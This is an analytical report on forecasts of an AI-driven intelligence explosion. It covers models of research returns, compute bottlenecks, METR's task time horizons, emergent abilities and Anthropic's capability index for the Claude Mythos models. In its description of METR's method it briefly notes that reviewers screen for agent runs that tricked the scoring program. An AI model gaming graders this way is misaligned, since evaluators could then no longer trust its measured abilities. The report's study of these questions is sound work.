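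The formula can also support the case for an explosion, because the limit rises steeply as the automated share of the work approaches 100%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that once AI can do 95% of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the last 5%, which then gets twenty times as much effort as before. Amdahl's law therefore implies slow progress only if AI remains unable to do a substantial part of the work.

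It also assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, researchers can substitute a little. With unlimited coding, a team might try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this substitution. Under its baseline assumption about how well one task can replace another, instant and unlimited coding would make research up to 3.7 times as productive, compared with 1.67 times if the mix were fixed.

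AI researchers fairly consistently expect finding good ideas to be the last part of their work to be automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty was in validation, because AI can produce many ideas but the valuable skill is telling the few good ones from the rest. A PhD student added that human experts with decades of experience struggle to do this.

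Software can also create bottlenecks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that needs two computing processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. Once that process uses almost no computing power, the other accounts for nearly all the computing power the system needs. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, code that runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can get only twice as fast. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. If a laboratory's rate of progress tripled, it would be important to see whether the rate kept rising the following year.

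### When the loop feeds itself

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the automated part as given. In a feedback loop that speed depends on earlier research. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, and most others who have modelled the loop use some version of an equation that economists developed for technological progress in general:

growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research. Economists usually put it at 1 or below, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

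Now suppose that AI supplies all the labour and the number of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call the returns to software research. If r is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is less than 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

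For example, if β is 1 and r is 1.3, each doubling of software quality takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 instead, each takes 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take less than a month with r at 1.3 and more than three years with r at 0.7. With r at 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 months, which is the mathematical meaning of "without limit". Real software would reach some physical limit before then. Eth and Davidson think that limit may be far off, because developers were already training the largest systems with nearly a hundred times as many calculations as the two estimate a human brain performs while a person grows up.

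These values are a good guide to the direction of change but a poor guide to its speed, which depends on λ and β separately. With β at 1, an r of 1.3 requires λ to be 1.3, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Eth and Davidson instead fix λ at 1, which changes the two factors to 0.85 and 1.35.

The change at r = 1 is also more gradual than it looks. With β at 1 again, an r of 1.05 counts as an explosion, yet after software had improved a thousandfold, a doubling would still take 71% as long as at the start. A fizzle can also begin very fast. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A government would have to deal with that rapid improvement whether or not progress later levelled off.

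### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For a rough example, Eth and Davidson took a study of algorithms of all kinds, in which the median algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year over several decades, which gives an r of about 4. They advise taking that figure with an especially large grain of salt. Tadepalli compared the main published estimates with a new one:

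| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson's range is high partly because they adjusted upwards for improvements that efficiency data don't capture, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. Each adjustment could raise r by up to a factor of two, but both are judgements rather than measurements.

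Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, also objects to using a single number. The standard equation treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one excellent one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research a chip delivers on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding researchers.

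An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability, based on how quickly AI has moved on to longer tasks, is 3.45. All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published measurements of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

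Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop already sustains itself, with people still doing much of the work. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point made research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, because Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. Reaching 15% would have required about a tenfold speedup over the same period. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average that includes the early months, when coding agents helped little, so the latest points may have raised productivity by more than that. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger.

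### Whether chips would become the bottleneck

The historical estimates of r all cover years in which laboratories acquired more computing power as well as more staff. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so some of the progress attributed to labour may have come from hardware. If so, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

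Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce chips, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, extra labour soon achieves almost nothing without extra chips, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

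Whitfill and Wu examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes. But the leading models also grew enormously, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

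The data can't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. They admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

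The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading model. Eth and Davidson think they often don't. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour could fix bugs before a run starts or work on methods that need few chips, such as writing better instructions for existing models. Eth and Davidson concede that if the best systems keep growing, small experiments may stop being informative.

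Evidence on the sources of past improvements favours the sceptics. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the models' size. The rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. If this continues, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms and still need bigger computers to benefit fully from them. However, the study covers models' initial training, and later refinements may behave differently.

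Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Its near-even result therefore omits a bottleneck that 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees raised. The assumption of fixed hardware, by contrast, understates the potential speedup, since a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in one of their models, but expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. A shortage of chips might then stretch an explosion from months into years without preventing it.

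### Why new evidence changes few minds

The main finding of CSET's workshop was that new data may not settle the dispute. People on both sides can explain why contrary results are temporary, and Toner and colleagues give two examples. AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which someone expecting slow progress could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software and would soon catch up. In the other example, AI can do a growing share of research tasks. One person concludes that progress will accelerate, while another thinks these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle faster.

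Each of these replies could still be wrong, but they can be tested. If poor software was the problem, performance should jump once developers supply better software. If AI is automating only easily checked tasks, it should keep failing at vague tasks while its scores on the easily checked ones rise.

The interviews suggest that where people work also affects which reply they find natural. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher explained that insiders had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Other participants noted that believers tend to join such companies, that the companies have investors to impress, and that academic culture rewards scepticism. Either explanation would lead us to expect confidence inside the companies,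 so that confidence is only weak evidence that the insiders are right.

The sample also calls for caution. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers. This makes it less surprising that 20 participants placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The sceptics' views are more informative. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, while 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, mostly about how strong the feedback loop would be.

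Field and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. Participants mentioned coding ability eight times and, in five interviews, a concrete demonstration such as AI discovering a new algorithm. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already done that before the interviews. Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%, which is equally consistent with all four of the workshop's models.

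### Which measurements could separate the models

Toner and colleagues list three groups of indicators: general abilities, benchmarks of AI research skill, and signs from inside AI companies. The first two can give early warning, because abilities exist before people use them. Company data reflect real work but tend to arrive late. Some indicators would distinguish between the four models much better than others.

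| Indicator | Timing | What it could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of coding and running experiments | Early | Very little, since all four models predict rising scores |
| Messy tasks, and learning new skills on the job | Early | Whether AI is reaching the work that the Amdahl model leaves to people |
| Benchmarks of research ideas and strategy | Early, if anyone builds them | The same, and more directly |
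| Algorithmic progress relative to research effort | Late | An explosion from a fizzle |
| New kinds of work for human researchers | Late | The expanding pie from the explosive model |
| Size of the tasks that staff hand to AI | Late | How far automation has gone, but not whether progress is accelerating |
| Hiring and layoffs | Very late | Little, since companies may sideline people before they stop hiring |

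The most useful early test is messy tasks, which have vague goals, a lot of context, other people involved and results that are hard to check. Test designers have largely avoided them. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for research ideas or for strategy and leadership. They suggest watching how long AI takes to progress from engineering to experiments and then to ideas, as a clue to when it might reach strategy and leadership.

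The most direct test of r is the rate of algorithmic progress, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. This rate means little unless the company also reports what it spent to achieve it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A large resulting increase in the rate of progress would point towards an explosion. If progress sped up by only a tenth, the company would be using far more computing power on AI coding for each improvement, as in a fizzle. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend in total on running AI for research, and outsiders still depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release.

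Late indicators also become less useful as progress speeds up. A six-month delay in the figures hardly matters when software takes a year to double in quality, but if quality doubles every month, the software will be 64 times better by the time anyone reads the figures. Secrecy would add to the delay. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release such models to the public.

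### From AI research to other fields

Even explosively fast progress in AI research inside AI companies would not by itself cure a disease or run a factory. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that an AI excellent at AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected such an AI to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two questions.

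One factor is sample efficiency, or how much an AI learns from each example. A teenager learning to drive has much more of it than self-driving software. The other is how far a field depends on serial experimentation, where researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next. Suppose engineers need five rounds of testing to perfect a battery, and each round takes a year because batteries age slowly. An AI that learned more from each round might need only two, but those would still take two years. Simulation or automated laboratories can shorten the rounds in some fields, but nobody yet knows how many fields this applies to.

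AI research could itself solve the first problem, since finding methods that learn from fewer examples is a normal research goal. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one. Without such methods, they think the loop could run on narrow abilities alone, while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve much more slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term and expect it to be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics.

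Toner and colleagues note that a lag between automated research and its wider effects could give governments time to respond. They propose measuring whether AI needs fewer examples to learn as companies automate their research, and how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real work. The lag would be shortest for jobs that resemble AI research. Hacking is one, because it requires coding skill and an attacker can often see within seconds whether an attempt worked.

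## The length of software tasks that AI can finish

Tadepalli's high estimate of the returns on capability rested on how quickly AI has moved to longer tasks. The best record of this comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI can do without help. Its chart of "time horizons" is now one of the main pieces of evidence for the threshold view. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

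### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The shortest tasks take seconds, and the longer ones include training a small machine-learning system. A program scores the results. Usually about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

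An AI agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the marking program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. With invented values of 6 for α and 0.6 for β, this happens when log₂(t) is 10, which gives a horizon of 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, at 207 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

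The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than the professionals.

### The series so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards, is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

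| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
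| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger set of tasks, the doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

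By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

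METR then built a new set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and released the results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's research skills are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

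### Whether the trend really sped up

The acceleration matters more for the dispute than the growth, but part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new ones 131. METR thinks the two sets probably measure slightly different things.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found a subtler problem with METR's formula, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, required a much larger one. The leading models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which would make progress in those years look faster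 than it was.

This can't explain the growth after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch. Nine months later, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was more than five times as long, a doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guesses. The horizons of individual models could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers, whose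 quick times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. If METR did this, the horizons of recent models are too low, and growth has been faster than the chart shows.

### How steady progress can look like a threshold

The earlier example of an agent with a fifty-step job follows a general rule. If each step succeeds with probability p and one uncorrected error ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A hundred-step job therefore succeeds 37% of the time when p is 0.99 and 90% of the time when p is 0.999.

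| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | below 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above. A company with a thousand-step job would notice nothing after the first improvement. After the second, the agent would finish the job about a third of the time, and after the third, nearly always. Its managers might well say that AI had crossed a threshold, even though each improvement had cut errors by the same factor.

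The calculation also shows how a horizon can grow exponentially without a dramatic change inside the model. An agent that makes one error in 100 steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, and at one error in 1,000 steps it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent has an even chance of finishing, so a horizon that doubles every four months may only require the error rate to halve in that time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

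METR's figures only partly fit this simple model. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports a ratio close to that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's older tasks, with a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be more than five times its 80% horizon.

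The steps in a real task are not independent or equally important. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which an early error made later ones more likely, though a model that reasoned before answering was still fairly accurate at its hundredth turn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An hour of human work also does not contain a fixed number of steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a long task may begin differently from a short one, so comparing the two does not show how often an agent fails at each stage.

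### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated whether abilities jump like this as models get bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it, small models lack it, and the small models' results couldn't be used to predict it. For example, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and then rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, a dangerous one might also appear without warning.

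Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how answers were scored. If a sum with four correct digits and one wrong one scores zero, a model that steadily gets more digits right will seem to learn addition suddenly. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how many corrections each needed, the improvement was gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

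Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that scoring without partial credit could hide gradual improvement. A bank transfer with one wrong digit still fails, so the jump in usefulness is real even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Researchers who measure that gradual improvement can see the jump coming.

Later work found that scoring methods do not explain every sudden jump in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump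 appear earlier. They used this to predict when models without the extra training would make the jump, even if that took up to about four times as much computing power. If computing power grew eightfold a year, that would give eight months' notice.

METR's chart looks smooth partly because it combines tasks of many different lengths. At any time, some of them are just becoming possible for AI, so the jumps on individual tasks average out. The tasks in a single occupation may all be of similar length, in which case AI could go from failing at them to succeeding within a year or two, even if overall progress is steady.

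### Four objections and METR's replies

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can check. Few jobs are like this. METR acknowledges the difference, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It argues that the length of tasks AI can finish may follow the same growth trend in other kinds of work, even if the lengths themselves differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

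The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that this reply still works. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures on real work from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap had also widened since June.

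Naam compares a measurement with an extrapolation, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so the internal horizon at 50% success is probably two or three hours, still far less than a working week. The same agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for making models run efficiently, which suggests that real software work can be messy too.

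Another objection is that METR compares AI with people who have never seen the project before, whereas an employee who knows the code might finish in a fraction of the time. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon falls well short of a day's work by an experienced employee. This doesn't change the horizon's growth rate if familiarity saves people about the same proportion of time on short tasks as on long ones, but it may save more on long tasks.

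The 50% standard sounds too low for almost any practical purpose. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate, and it expects the 99% horizon to show a similar trend. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. But a firm also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is, and the estimate depends on how success is assumed to fall with task length. If errors arrive at a constant rate, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. Under the logistic curve with a β of 0.6, it would be 12 minutes.

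AI models fail some tasks on every attempt. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Because it always fails about a third of them, more attempts can't raise the share it completes far beyond two thirds. METR concedes that a model's performance at its 50% horizon lies somewhere between succeeding at half the tasks and succeeding half the time at each. Newer models complete some tasks that all earlier ones failed, as Claude Mythos 5 did in June, but a company that has only GPT-5 still needs a person for the third it always fails.

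### Two rewrites that took AI beyond the scale

In 2026 engineers gave AI agents jobs far longer than anything in METR's original set. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Moving its roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of this with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

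These two cases don't show time horizons of a year, because METR measures what an agent completes alone, and in both cases an engineer was there to notice when the work went wrong and redirect it. METR also excludes jobs that divide easily into independent pieces, since completing a thousand one-hour problems doesn't show that an agent can complete a longer one. A rewrite is easier to divide than most large projects because agents can convert many files separately, though someone must make sure that the pieces work together.

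Rewrites are also unusually easy to check. The old program defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run existing tests on the new version, or give both versions the same input and compare the output. An agent can do this thousands of times and correct its own errors, which the simple pⁿ calculation leaves out. Such tests miss faults nobody thought to test for, and a team designing a new product has no old version to compare with. Still, a year of work for a team became a few months of work for one engineer with some support, and in this kind of work the remaining person no longer slows the process much.

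### What the trend means for each view

Both sides expected benchmark scores to rise, so the rise in METR's time horizons is weak evidence for either. The shape of the curve is slightly more informative. A feedback loop with r above 1 would make each doubling come sooner than the last, producing a hyperbolic curve. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. This is only slight evidence against the threshold view, because AI was doing little AI research in those years.

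Someone expecting a threshold would predict the faster pace since then, but another plausible explanation is that developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on METR's January figures, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. By November 2026, growth had not slowed. As a rough guess, sustained acceleration of this size had a 70% chance under the threshold view and a 45% chance under the tool view. That ratio of about 1.6 would raise an undecided person's confidence in the threshold view from 50% to 61%.

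However, the doubling time has not continued to shrink much. According to Naam, *AI 2027* implied that by 2027 AI would manage tasks that take people years. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of one working week in November 2026 would grow to one working year in mid-2028.

AI's weaker results on real work favour the tool view, whose proponents predicted that tests a computer can mark would overstate AI's abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, staff found none of them useful. Kapoor said that this kind of failure did not surprise him. But METR's ratings for designing evaluations rose from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above" for Claude Opus 5.5 by November. According to Naam, OpenAI's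 horizon on its own staff's work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. If that horizon also began to double every four months, the tool view would lose its best explanation for why benchmark results are so far ahead of results on real work.

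## Claude Mythos and the search for faster progress inside Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the company's internal index of AI ability jumped. Anthropic had already handed much of its programming to Claude. If Claude's help caused the jump, the feedback loop that the threshold view relies on had started, and the next few models should have risen further and further above the old trend.

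### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark can't show a change of pace for long, because it stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare students who have sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, each model has an ability C, and Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

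expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the steepness were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, a model with ability ten points above the difficulty should score 88%. Since the formula links every test to every model, a few scores are enough to estimate a new model's ability, though with wide error bars.

Podcast host Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Epoch's index rose at a steady pace from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. People invented those models, so faster growth in the index isn't by itself evidence of AI-driven research.

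Anthropic applied the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch's. Most of those benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable set of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

### The jump and its possible causes

Before April, the best Claude models had been gaining about 14 points a year. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. Wiblin read the original chart as showing six months of progress in three. Anthropic also compared the rate of progress before and after a chosen break in the trend. Progress was 1.86 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It was 4.3 times as fast after a break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,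 but that figure reflects little more than a single jump over two months.

If AI caused the jump, it did so through earlier Claude models, since Mythos Preview could hardly have sped up its own creation. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made those gains without significant help from AI. It considers these interviews its most direct evidence, but it can't publish the details, so outsiders mostly have to take its conclusion on trust.

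Model size is a more ordinary explanation. Wiblin passes on a rumour that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models. Larger models generally perform better, and Anthropic may have trained one of this size sooner than the old trend implied. Ramez Naam suggested that Claude had simply caught up. In his comparison, Claude moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, while the industry as a whole did not speed up. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions whether that comparison means anything.

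These explanations lead to different predictions. If AI-assisted research is compounding, each model helps to build a better successor, so later models should rise further and further above the old line. Smaller Claude models should rise above it too, because the same researchers build them with the same help. If size was the cause, later models should follow a line parallel to the old one, smaller models should stay on the old line, and another step should come whenever Anthropic trains a new largest model.

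### What the later models showed

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Score on Anthropic's index, with 95% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | 5.8 points above the old line |
| Opus 4.7 | April | – | On the old line |
| Opus 4.8 | May | – | On the old line |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | About as far above it as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | Summer | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | About as far above it as the Mythos models |
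| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | About as far above it as the Mythos models |

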